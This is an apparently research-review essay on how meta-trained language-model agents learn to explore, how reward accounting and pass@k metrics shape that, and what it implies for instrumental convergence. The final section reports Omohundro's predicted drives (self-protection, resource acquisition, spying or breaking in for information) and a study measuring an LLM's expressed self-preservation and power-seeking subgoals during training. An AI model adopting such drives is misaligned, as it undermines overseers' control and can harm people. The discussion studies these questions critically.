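That looks like an agent giving up reward for information, especially since Sokoban, the one task with nothing hidden, shows no early loss. But LaMer also trained on fewer first attempts, eight per task in each update against GiGPO's 24, which may explain why they were worse. In a second experiment with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, better later attempts did not require worse first ones. LaMer solved 47.7% of MineSweeper boards on the first attempt and 65.6% within three, while GiGPO solved 39.1% and 42.2%.

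The later gains are easier to attribute, because training over several attempts evidently taught LaMer's model to use its earlier ones. GiGPO's model had no access to its earlier attempts in the main comparison, but giving it that memory raised its success rate within three attempts on MineSweeper only from 55.1% to 60.4%, well short of LaMer's 74.4%. The form of the memory also mattered. LaMer reached 80.5% with only its reflections in context and 69.5% with only the raw record of its moves.

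*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* also tests other discount factors. Success within three attempts was highest at 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, and at 0.9 on MineSweeper. The paper's explanation is that a higher factor encourages more exploration, and that tasks differ in how much they need. This can't be the whole explanation. The closer the factor is to 1, the closer the training score comes to success within three attempts, so a high factor should have done well on all three tasks if training always found the best policy for its score. A high factor probably makes training harder, because luck in later attempts then adds more noise to the credit for each early action. The test also measured success rates rather than exploration, so it doesn't show directly that a higher factor made the agents explore more.

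### What success within *k* attempts hides

Researchers often report only the last number in each of those lists, called pass@k, which is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in its first $k$ attempts. In the worked example, the exploring agent solves 0%, 90% and 99% of tasks within one, two and three attempts, and the direct agent solves 50%, 75% and 87.5%. The explorer would look better in a table with only the three-attempt figures. Readers would not see that it used its first attempt to explore, when a direct attempt would have succeeded half the time, or that it used 2.1 attempts on average against the direct agent's 1.75.

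The full list shows the delay, but it still counts all failures the same, whether the agent orders the wrong shoes or runs out of time while browsing. In the simulation the agent simply starts again after either failure, while a real customer would have to return the shoes. The measure also assumes that someone can recognise a success. LaMer's trials stop when the environment reports that the task is done, and a user without such a signal would have to check up to three results.

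Another difficulty is that success within $k$ attempts can't fall as $k$ grows. Even an agent that learned nothing would produce a rising curve if it had some chance of succeeding on each attempt.

### Rewarding improvement over the previous attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, set out to train for the final attempt instead of the total over all attempts. Their main interest was games against opponents with exploitable habits, where an agent can use early rounds to find a weakness. Each attempt earns the change in return since the one before. If $R_n$ is the return of attempt $n$, and the starting point is zero, three attempts earn

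$$R_1+(R_2-R_1)+(R_3-R_2)=R_3.$$

The weights on the three returns are 0, 0 and 1. A bad first attempt lowers the first reward but increases the next improvement by the same amount. Yang and colleagues therefore write that the model has no incentive to maximise reward in its first two attempts.

Their list of training settings, however, includes LaMer's discount of 0.6 between attempts. If this simply discounts the later differences, the early returns no longer cancel:

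$$R_1+\gamma(R_2-R_1)+\gamma^2(R_3-R_2)=(1-\gamma)R_1+\gamma(1-\gamma)R_2+\gamma^2R_3.$$

The weights become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36, so the first attempt counts for slightly more than the last. LaMer's score uses the same weights. If an agent keeps solving a task once it has solved it, it improves only at its first success, and the two methods give it the same score.

The formula that Yang and colleagues print for the credit of an action is different again. It adds up the discounted *total credit* of each later attempt, but the second attempt's credit already includes the third's, so the third difference enters twice. For an action in the first attempt, with $\Delta_n$ for the improvement in attempt $n$, the formula gives

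$$\Delta_1+0.6\,\Delta_2+(0.36+0.36)\,\Delta_3,$$

which puts weights of 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72 on the returns. With the third return held fixed, a success on the second attempt would count slightly against what the agent did on the first. This is probably a slip in the notation, because the LaMer formula that inspired it adds up each later attempt's own return, without any double counting.

The appendix repeats the 0.6 but doesn't specify how it applies to the differences. Simple discounting is the likelier reading because the code that Yang and colleagues released builds on LaMer's, according to the accompanying notes. Under both readings, the first attempt has a weight of 0.4. "Final-episode optimisation" describes the objective in the paper, but the training probably optimised something else.

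The difference is large enough to reverse the worked example. Suppose all three attempts take place and an agent that succeeds once can repeat what worked. The direct agent then succeeds on 50%, 75% and 87.5% of its first, second and third attempts, and the explorer on 0%, 90% and 99%. Their scores are:

| Scoring rule | Weights | Direct | Explore first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, no discount | 0, 0, 1 | 0.875 | 0.99 |
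| Improvement, simple discount | 0.4, 0.24, 0.36 | 0.695 | 0.57 |
| Improvement, formula as printed | 0.4, −0.12, 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Every success counts equally | 1, 1, 1 | 2.125 | 1.89 |

Exploring first wins only under the undiscounted rule.

Yang and colleagues report a "slow-start, high-finish" pattern. On Sokoban, MAGE's success rate rose from 40.6% on the first attempt to 77.3%, while their versions of GiGPO and LaMer finished at 71.9% and 68.8%. On Webshop, MAGE's rate rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth attempt. They say the Sokoban result confirms that training for the final attempt encourages probing.

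But MAGE's success rate counts success within $k$ attempts, so it can only rise as $k$ grows. If each Sokoban attempt had an independent 40.6% chance of success, the model would solve 79% of puzzles within three attempts without any learning. Attempts at the same puzzle are far from independent, as GiGPO's climb from 41.6% to only 44.1% in the LaMer experiments shows, so MAGE very likely did learn from its failures. It is less clear whether it deliberately did worse at the start. Sokoban shows the player the whole board, which leaves little for a probing attempt to discover, and a weak first attempt may just be the best the model could do.

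Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of replacing improvements with ordinary returns, the reward rule used in LaMer. The final success rate on a set of household tasks fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%, but on Webshop the agent improved by less than one point over its attempts. LaMer, with ordinary returns and the same base model, had gone from 67.8% to 89.1% on Webshop. The two setups differ in several ways, including whether the model reasons at length before acting, so the Webshop failure may be due to another setting or an unlucky training run rather than the reward rule.

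### Counting every success

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used cumulative scoring. Its method, ORBIT, gives a model three attempts at a game and scores the model on the number of successes. The trial continues after a success.

Whether an agent should sacrifice an early success for information under this score depends on how it can use that success later. If the agent can repeat a success, an early one can earn reward up to three times, and the direct agent comes out ahead, as the last row of the table shows. Adding attempts wouldn't help the explorer in this example, because it misses at least one success on average however long the trial is, while the direct agent misses slightly less than one.

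Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, then tested them on two new ones, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They report the success rate of each attempt separately, so any loss on early attempts is visible. On the third attempt, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 55% of mazes and 59% of Mastermind codes. A model trained on single attempts at the same games solved 45% and 21%.

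With larger models, third-attempt success rose the most. First-attempt success rose only a little, and for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, it could even fall. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may devote more of the early interaction to gathering information. A more mundane possible explanation is how they chose which model to report. For each size, they picked the point in training with the highest third-attempt success and ignored the first attempt, even though the training score counted both equally.

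After failing once in a maze, ORBIT's agent visited 4.69 new squares, the agent trained on single attempts visited 4.11, and the untrained model visited 1.64. Training on single attempts therefore produced most of the increase over the untrained model. Trying somewhere new after a failure also needn't sacrifice reward, because the old route has just failed to reach the goal.

### Leaving some answers out

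Search agents offer a more direct comparison between scoring early attempts and ignoring them. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, a model called MR-Search searches for information, answers a question, reflects, and then searches and answers again. At test time, it gets no feedback on whether an answer was right. Training normally gives every answer the same weight, but with an optional mask, only the last two of four answers count.

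Masking raised accuracy on ASearcher, whose questions need long searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%. It lowered accuracy on all seven other question sets, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. Those seven share one body of training questions, while ASearcher has its own, so the results are closer to one training setup in which masking hurt and one in which it helped than to eight independent comparisons. The gain on ASearcher could also partly be chance, since it was measured on about 1,400 test questions.

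The losses are consistent with Beck and colleagues' warning that masking leaves the agent less to learn from during training. Searches that help an agent answer now mostly help it answer later too, so scoring early answers probably wasn't discouraging exploration. On questions that take many searches, early answers may be premature more often, and rewarding correct ones could discourage a longer investigation.

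Another test removed the opposite half of the score by setting the discount factor to zero, so each answer kept its own reward but got no credit for later answers. Average accuracy on the seven sets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%, compared with 44.2% under masking. Scoring early answers both for themselves and for what they led to apparently improved accuracy.

MR-Search evaluates only the agent's last answer, after a fixed number of rounds. If the agent finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one, that counts as a failure, whereas a measure of success within $k$ attempts would count it as a success. Neither measure records how good the first answer was.

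### Scoring the reasoning before an answer

In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the same accounting problem inside a single answer. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before giving a solution. Qu and colleagues divide this text into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which mark a change of approach. Standard training gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, so all the reasoning before it is unscored exploration. The model isn't penalized for trying a wrong approach if it still reaches the right answer. But training also reinforces every episode of a successful output equally, including the useless ones.

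To see what the extra reasoning achieved, they cut it off at various points and made the model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answer immediately. DeepSeek-R1 was a leading reasoning model of early 2025. On problems where the model wrote more than 40 episodes, accuracy didn't rise steadily with further reasoning and sometimes fell. Stopping earlier and taking a majority vote over several immediate answers worked better. The model could explore without penalty but used much of that freedom badly, like the models that JafariRaviz and colleagues tested.

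Their remedy adds a reward for progress. Let $J_j$ be the chance that the model answers correctly if it has to stop after episode $j$. That episode earns

$$r_j=J_j-J_{j-1},$$

which training multiplies by a constant and adds to the reward for the final answer. An episode that lifts the chance from 0.4 to 0.6 earns 0.2, a redundant check earns nothing, and a wrong turn that lowers the chance to 0.5 loses 0.1. DREAM's explorer earned a similar payment, but for a better guess about the task instead of a better chance of solving it.

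Summed over a whole output, these rewards cancel like MAGE's undiscounted improvements and leave only the difference between the end and the start. However, the general form of the method credits each episode only with the change it makes. A detour that makes the current best guess worse but prepares a later breakthrough therefore loses progress reward, and only the final answer can make up for it. Exploration is penalized again, but only when it makes the guess worse. The reinforcement learning version penalizes detours less. It cuts the reasoning at a random point and compares answers given immediately with answers given after further reasoning, so a detour after the cut does no harm if the model recovers by the end.

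Qu and colleagues place their method between E-RL², which they associate with pure exploration, and RL², which they associate with pure exploitation. The second label is too strong, because RL² explored in one of Norman and Clune's bandits. But the progress reward is between the two in one respect, because it scores the early episodes without requiring each one to contain a correct answer.

On five sets of mathematics problems, standard training raised the average accuracy of one 1.5-billion-parameter model from 54.5% to 55.0%, and training with the progress reward raised it to 55.9%. For another model the figures were 44.9%, 46.0% and 47.1%. The gains over standard training are about one point, but the models also needed roughly a third fewer tokens for the same performance. Qu and colleagues also penalized the first model directly for length, and its average fell to 50.8%, with lower accuracy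 on all five sets. A length penalty lowers the reward for every episode, including the ones that lead to the answer.

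## Can an agent seem to pay for information without weighing its later use?

Most of the agents described so far learned to explore because training credited early actions with later rewards. Some agents explore without such credit. They may even give up expected reward while exploring, which looks from the outside just like trading reward for information.

### Exploring without a bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Micah Rentschler and Jesse Roberts tested whether an agent will explore when it gets no bonus for novelty or for reducing uncertainty. They expected it to do so under three conditions:

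1. The same task recurs over many episodes, so early discoveries stay useful.
2. The agent remembers earlier episodes.
3. Training credits an action with rewards from later episodes.

Their agent was Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, which they retrained as a value network. It reads the last $X$ tokens (small pieces of text) of its record of actions, observations and rewards, and estimates the value of each action it could take next. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the target

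$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the action, $h'$ is the agent's history after it, and $Q$ is the network's own estimate. At the end of an episode, a separate factor, $\gamma_{\text{episode}}$, takes the place of $\gamma$. At 0.9, the target includes rewards from later episodes of the trial. At 0, it stops with the current episode.

Rentschler and Roberts call the objective purely greedy because it has no exploration bonus. With $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0.9$, however, it sums discounted reward across episodes, so the best policy may well give up reward for information. The agent has a reason to look beyond the current episode unless $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0$.

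The experiments used two kinds of task. One was a three-armed bandit, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability and an episode is a single pull. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes that the agent must avoid, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. After each episode the trial ends with probability $1/n$, so it lasts $n$ episodes on average.

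### What happened when they removed each condition

The scores below run from 0, the average of an agent that acts at random, to 1, the average of one that knows the task. The standard setup had $n=30$, $X=1024$ and $\gamma_{\text{episode}}=0.9$, and each row changes one setting.

| Setting | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Trials of 10 episodes on average | 0.509 | 0.441 |
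| Trials of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Trials of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit across episodes | little change, no figure given | 0.408 |

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration needs recurring tasks and memory, while credit across episodes is sometimes dispensable. (They also write that the standard agent closed 55.2% of the gap on Frozen Lake, and don't explain why this differs from 0.670.)

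The scores collapse without recurrence or memory, but that doesn't show that the agent stopped exploring. When every trial lasts one pull, the arms are new each time, so no agent can do better than chance. Thompson sampling follows the same rule however long the trial is. Its score still fell from 0.614 with long trials to −0.066 with single pulls, because it had no later pulls on which to use what it found. An agent that forgets what it found will also score badly, whether or not it explored.

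Rentschler and Roberts define exploratory behaviour as forgoing immediate reward for information, but they judge it by total reward. A high total shows that the agent acquired information and used it. Finding out whether the agent gave up immediate reward to do so would require comparing each action with the greedy one, and they report no such comparison.

### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

The surprising result is the bandit without credit across episodes. There the network learns to predict only the immediate reward of each arm. If its predictions were accurate, the agent would always take the greedy action and its sacrifice would be zero on every pull. Yet it did about as well as before. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agent was doing something close to Thompson sampling by accident:

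1. Thompson sampling draws one plausible value for each arm from the agent's beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw.
2. An ordinary network estimates an average instead of drawing a value at random, so it shouldn't behave this way.
3. A transformer, the type of network that Llama is, may react to irrelevant details of a long and messy history. Its estimates then vary much as random draws would.
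4. While the agent knows little, the estimates vary a lot, and different arms come out on top. The agent pulls them because they look best at that moment, and the pulls happen to be informative.
5. As results accumulate, the estimates settle and the agent stays with one arm.

On the pseudo-Thompson sampling account, the agent gains information as a by-product of acting on uncertain estimates. A chance error in those estimates may lead it to pull an arm with a lower expected reward. That would be a real sacrifice, but the agent wouldn't be making it for the sake of later pulls.

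Their evidence comes from giving the agent the same three arms repeatedly, each time with different random experience in its memory. Its choices differed widely between runs at first and became more uniform as it learned.

Greedy play would produce the same pattern. Suppose each arm's success rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All three arms then start with an expected reward of 1/2, so any first pull is greedy, and an irrelevant detail can decide the choice. If the pull fails, that arm's expected reward drops to 1/3 and an untried arm becomes the greedy choice. A greedy agent therefore tries new arms whenever the current one does poorly, without giving up expected reward. By a rough calculation, it would score about 0.7 over 30 pulls, as good as the trained agent. An accurate network could therefore have done well here without any random-looking estimates.

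Rentschler and Roberts didn't test such an agent. Their closest baseline takes a random action some of the time and scored 0.499. To show that the trained agent was sampling, they would have needed to hold its evidence about the arms fixed, vary only the irrelevant details, and check whether the frequency with which it chose each arm matched the probability that the arm was best. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of their account.

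### Random play did some of the work

Rentschler and Roberts trained the network entirely on records of uniformly random play. This avoided the problem that Norman and Clune described, because the training data contained every kind of action, however low the network's estimates for it were. The network could first learn how to use information and then learn the value of gathering it. So the results don't show whether the agent would still explore if it had to collect its own training data.

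Before each test, they also filled the agent's memory with random play. They don't specify whether this came from the task under test or from other tasks. If it came from the same task, it had already provided much of the information the agent would have gained by exploring. The varied first choices suggest that it came from other tasks, since hundreds of pulls of the same three arms would normally reveal the best one. Even then, the random play gave the network the kind of irrelevant detail that pseudo-Thompson sampling depends on. They report no test that began with an empty memory.

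An earlier experiment suggests that random play mattered. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts trained a larger Llama model on Frozen Lake, with targets that counted rewards only up to the end of each episode. When the model chose every action from the start of a test, it settled into poor routes. They therefore made it act at random at first and gradually gave it control over the first twenty episodes. Even so, it often failed to explore the whole map. It avoided the holes but walked the same loop until it ran out of steps. One remedy they proposed was to credit actions with rewards from future episodes.

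The later paper did this, and on Frozen Lake the credit raised the score from 0.408 to 0.670. This is the best evidence in the paper that later rewards can shape exploration. The 95% intervals around the two scores don't overlap, but they come from 100 test runs and probably don't reflect differences between training runs.

It is still unclear whether the better agent gave up any reward to explore. Until it finds the goal, searching is also its only way to earn reward in the current episode. Once it knows one route, it could risk losing reward by looking for a shorter one. For example, an agent that knows an eight-step route can count on a reward of 0.125, and a four-step route would double that in every later episode. Rentschler and Roberts don't report how often their agents took such a risk, but they mention runs in which the agent found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.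 In ten runs on one map, the agent spent 0.0% of its steps in the first three episodes on the goal square, so its early wandering didn't replace any reward it knew how to get.

### PEARL acts on a guess

PEARL samples by design. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, based it on posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling from single arms to whole tasks. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) describes the basic method: draw one possible environment from the current beliefs, work out the best policy for it, and follow that policy for an episode. PEARL learns to do this in four steps:

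1. An encoder turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a code $z$ that represents the task.
2. The agent draws one value of $z$.
3. It acts for a whole episode as if that value were correct.
4. It adds the episode to its experience and returns to step 1.

The distribution starts broad, so the agent tries quite different guesses, and then narrows as evidence comes in. Training optimizes the policy for reward in the current episode given $z$ and gives it no credit for the information the episode reveals.

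*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that VariBAD also infers a distribution over tasks, but its policy receives the distribution's mean and variance, while PEARL's policy receives only a single sample. PEARL's policy therefore has no measure of how uncertain the inference is, and can't choose to gather evidence before acting on the sampled task.

Rakelly and colleagues tested PEARL on a simulated robot that had to find a goal somewhere on a semicircle and earned reward only when close to it. PEARL began to adapt after an average of five episodes. When they gave PEARL a single best estimate instead of a distribution to draw guesses from, it failed to explore effectively, because its exploration had come from the randomness of those guesses. An agent that weighed the value of information could have searched the semicircle systematically without randomness.

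Guesses that last a whole episode can make this kind of exploration look very deliberate. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the example of an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. An agent that guesses once per episode walks $N$ steps straight to one end and learns for certain where the reward is. One that makes a new guess at every step keeps changing direction and needs at least $2^N$ episodes, on average, to earn its first reward. The first agent is only walking to where it has assumed the reward is, though it may seem determined to find out.

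### A sacrifice without a calculation

Posterior sampling gives up expected reward in the example where the safe arm yields 0.5 and the unknown arm is good in 30% of tasks. On the first pull, the agent guesses with probability 0.3 that the unknown arm is good and pulls it, giving up 0.2 in expected reward. The average loss on the first pull is therefore 0.06, all of which counts under cumulative scoring.

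After one try, the agent knows what the arm pays and always makes the right choice. Until then, it tries the arm with probability 0.3 on every pull. These are the expected total rewards:

| Pulls in the trial | Always safe | Posterior sampling | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.82 | 6.15 |

Posterior sampling doesn't compare the initial loss from exploring with the larger gain that follows, although its rewards over ten pulls would show both, just as they would for an agent that made the comparison. It tries the unknown arm 30% of the time even in a trial of one pull, where the information can't be of any use. In a trial of ten, it often waits several pulls before trying the arm, when the best policy would try it at once.

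*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* describes a gambler with the same problem, who plays a machine with many arms until some friends arrive. If the friends are likely to arrive before the gambler could try every arm, it is better to settle for a good arm than to keep looking for the best. Thompson sampling does not factor in the time left, so it may keep looking.

### An informative action it never takes

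Posterior sampling can also fail to collect information that would be very valuable. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an example with $K$ ordinary actions. One of them, chosen at random, gives a reward of 1, and the others give 0. An extra action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the winning action. This reward never exceeds 1/2, so posterior sampling never chooses the extra action, even though trying it once would identify the winning action.

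An agent using posterior sampling guesses which action is the winner and takes that action, since it is the best response to the guess. The agent never takes the extra action, because that is not the best response to any guess. With $K=10$ and ten pulls, it rules out the ordinary actions one by one and earns 5.5 on average, while starting with the extra action would earn about 9.1.

With ten ordinary actions, the extra action is even the greedy choice, with an average reward of about 0.146 compared with 0.1 for any of the others. Posterior sampling thus gives up 0.046 in expected reward on the first pull and also gets less information. The reward it gives up depends on which guesses are plausible, and giving it up is only sometimes a sensible way to get information.

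The eleven-armed bandit of Wang and colleagues had the same structure, because its informative arm was never the best one. Their agent learned to pull it anyway, so posterior sampling can't explain its behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that even ideal posterior sampling would do poorly in their bus world for the same reason. It would ride one bus at a time and never read the map.

Posterior sampling can be inefficient even when no action serves only to gather information. Zintgraf and colleagues compared it with the Bayes-optimal strategy in a small grid with a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal strategy systematically searches the squares where the goal could be. Posterior sampling picks one of those squares, takes the shortest route there, then picks another, so it crosses the same squares repeatedly. Posterior sampling took six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal, while the Bayes-optimal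 strategy matched that agent from the second episode.

Russo and Van Roy proposed a rule that does take information into account. Information-directed sampling chooses the action probabilities $\pi$ that minimise

$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the expected regret of the next action and $g$ is the information it is expected to give about which action is best. This rule selects the revealing action in their example. In the example of the safe and the unknown arm, it works out to trying the unknown arm with probability 0.75. However, the rule depends only on the agent's current beliefs, so the probability is still 0.75 when there is only one pull left. The agent pays for information on purpose, but without checking whether it will have a chance to use it.

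### The same score from a different rule

Posterior sampling could also arise in a network that never trains on reward. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action for a task from a record of earlier interactions. It explores when it chooses its own actions in a new task, although it was never explicitly trained to. In theory, a perfect version would predict the probability that each action is the best, and choosing actions according to those probabilities is posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling.

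Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, checked whether real networks of this kind meet two requirements of that theory. The first is that records containing the same evidence should lead to the same action probabilities. To test this, they sorted the results in each record by size, or replaced individual rewards while preserving the relevant totals. The network's probabilities shifted systematically in every test, each of which used 5,000 sampled bandits. When they made the network ignore the order of results, it still reacted to the replaced rewards.

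The second requirement is that a network's action probabilities should stay the same on average when it continues the record with its own predicted actions and rewards. Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards, and these failed nearly every test. One of them still earned almost the same reward as Thompson sampling in bandits with normally distributed rewards.

With so many samples, even small departures from the theory count as failures, so the networks may still roughly approximate posterior sampling. Chen and colleagues also didn't test the Llama agents. But their results show that an agent can match Thompson sampling's score without following its rule, and Rentschler and Roberts's only evidence for their account was similar scores and increasingly uniform choices.

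## What does exploration by a meta-trained agent show about instrumental behaviour?

Whether an agent weighs the later use of information matters partly because of a broader prediction about advanced AI. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources, unless designers explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, although nobody gave it the goal of getting money. Omohundro expects such systems to seek information too, by trading for it, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

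The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits informal versions of the thesis to Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and tries to state precisely what is right about it.

Information is a natural candidate for a means to many different goals. A lone agent can always ignore a free observation, so the information can't have negative value for it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) traces this result to Blackwell (1953) and Howard (1966). The result holds for any goal, but the value may be small.

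A meta-trained agent that explores looks like a small example of the thesis. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts compare it to a child playing hide-and-seek who looks in unfamiliar places because what she learns may help her find more friends in later rounds, not because she is curious. They ask whether machines can learn to do the same. Their experiments and the others described so far are relevant to this question, but "the agent explores in order to earn more later" combines several claims that need different evidence.

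### Four claims

- **Origin:** training reinforced the exploration only through the reward it led to later.
- **Price:** the agent gives up reward that counts toward its training score.
- **Sensitivity:** the agent explores more when the information is more useful, and less when it costs more or when little time is left to use it.
- **Generality:** the agent also does this in tasks that training did not include, and ideally for new goals.

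An agent can satisfy some of these conditions and fail others. A robot chef that learned to open every cupboard on an unscored evening satisfies the origin condition but gives up no scored reward. Posterior sampling, which acts on a random guess about the task, can give up scored reward regardless of how much time is left. An agent that memorised a good opening for its training tasks may have given up reward for information in all of them, yet do nothing sensible in a new one.

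The convergence thesis depends most on sensitivity and generality, because it predicts what an agent will do in a new situation from its goal. How much the agent would sacrifice for information matters for judging the danger. An agent that explores when it loses nothing by doing so is much less worrying than one that would accept or cause large losses to find something out.

### What each accounting scheme can test

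How an experiment counts rewards limits which of these claims it can support. Generality isn't in the table because it depends on the test tasks, not on which rewards count.

| Reward accounting | Origin | Price | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early rewards don't count | Yes, almost by construction | No | To usefulness and time, but not to lost reward |
| Early rewards count in part | Yes, if the agent makes a scored sacrifice | Yes, in proportion to the weight | Yes |
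| Every reward counts | Yes, if the agent makes a scored sacrifice | Yes | Yes |
| Training rewards information directly | No | Only beyond what the payment covers | Only after subtracting the payment |

If training with E-RL² made an agent explore more in its unscored episodes, later reward must be the reason. But some of the exploration may predate that training. An untrained network acts more or less at random, and training does little to remove harmless wandering from unscored episodes. A language model also starts with habits learned from predicting human text.

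A single measurement can be misleading, as a study of a different instrumental behaviour shows. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) measured how often OLMo-3, an open language model, expressed power-seeking subgoals such as self-preservation. The model was tested at several points during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The rate was 25.0% before this training began, 46.1% near step 200 and 11.8% at the end. A test only near step 200 would have suggested that reinforcement learning makes such behaviour more common. Anyone who tested only at the end would have attributed the behaviour to this training, although it was more than twice as common beforehand. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The study doesn't measure information-seeking, but a claim about the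 origin of exploration needs the same comparison across training.

When every reward counts, an experiment can show that an exploratory action earns less immediate reward than the greedy one. Immediate reward then can't be why training favoured the action, which supports the view that training favoured it for the later rewards it led to. The action could still be an accident, caused for example by noisy value estimates. Researchers can check for this by cutting off credit for later rewards. Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent did about as well without that credit, so its exploration probably didn't depend on it.

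A failure to explore under cumulative scoring is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have found the best policy for its score or gotten stuck on a worse one. In either case, it might explore readily if exploring reduced its score less.

Rewarding an agent directly for information weakens the claim that its exploration arose as a means to task reward. DREAM's explorer earned reward for improving a guess about the task, so information was its goal rather than a means to another one. The designers had already decided what the information was useful for. HyperX is a mixed case, because temporary bonuses got its agent to start climbing the mountain and task reward then sustained the behaviour.

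First-Explore trains one policy to explore and another to exploit. Its explorer is evidence that exploration can be learned because it helps earn later reward, but not that the explorer responds to how much reward exploring gives up or how much time remains. Those factors enter only after training, in the search that combines the two policies. Norman and Clune add that the explorer doesn't learn to gather information that would improve its own later exploration.

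### If exploring is free, is it instrumental at all?

One objection is that exploring in an unscored episode isn't a means to anything, because the agent has to do something until scoring begins and gives up no reward by opening a cupboard instead of standing still.

However, whether a behaviour is instrumental depends on why it occurs, so an action can be instrumental even if it sacrifices no reward. A traveller who studies a map while waiting for a train gives up nothing, but still does it to find the way. Unscored actions also usually compete for a limited number of steps, as the coloured and grey buses did in DREAM's bus world. An agent that reliably chooses the useful observation when others would sacrifice no more reward is acting for a purpose. If it chooses among them at random, the objection holds for that agent.

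These replies show that exploration can be instrumental when it sacrifices no reward, but such exploration is weak evidence for the convergence thesis. Observing without losing reward can't hurt a lone agent, so even the slightest preference for a better outcome is reason enough to do it. Omohundro's more alarming examples, spying and breaking in, take effort and carry risk. How an agent explores when it loses no reward may also be a poor guide to how it explores when it must give some up, as RL²'s contrasting results on Norman and Clune's two bandits show.

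Even free observations can do harm when other people are involved. *Seen Is Set in Stone* cites a 1971 result that traders can be worse off if the outcome is announced before they trade. For example, two shipowners who would insure each other's cargo can't do so once everyone knows which ship has sunk. The paper tests language-model agents in invented worlds, including one where the agent can travel back in time to make a single change and must decide which records to read beforehand. Under one set of rules, reading a record has no downside, but in other cases it has consequences that the agent needs to plan around. This test is useful because an agent that always looks, whatever the consequences, isn't treating information as a means to its goal.

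### Is the sacrifice only a habit?

A second objection applies even to agents that give up scored reward. During training, the outer loop favoured actions whose later gain outweighed their early loss, and the trained network may repeat those actions without comparing the gain and loss itself. Similarly, a young squirrel gives up food when it buries nuts before its first winter. This behaviour evolved because buried nuts feed squirrels later, but the squirrel probably doesn't compare the food it gives up with the food it will get.

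Norman and Clune suggest that with a suitable series of training tasks and enough computing power, First-Explore could learn "powerful exploration heuristics", including an analogue of curiosity. A curious agent would seek information without first considering how it could use it.

Even if the objection is right, a habit that exists because of later rewards still occurs because of what it makes possible, and it still gives up real reward. But the objection weakens the case for the convergence thesis, because a habit tied to the training tasks is little evidence of what the agent would do elsewhere. A fixed habit also wouldn't respond to changed conditions, so researchers can test for one by changing how much reward exploration gives up, how useful the information is or how much time is left, without any further training, and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

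The economic model in *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition* (Davies, 2026) gives the best policy for an agent that tracks a changing quantity and pays for more precise information about it. The agent should buy more information if it is more patient, or if the quantity changes more slowly, which keeps the information useful for longer. But when the quantity changes more slowly, the agent's spending on information rises by more than its losses from poor estimates fall. An agent can therefore be right to gather more information in one environment than in another, yet earn less total reward there. Rentschler and Roberts judged exploration by total reward, which would not show this extra exploration, so researchers need to record the exploratory actions themselves.

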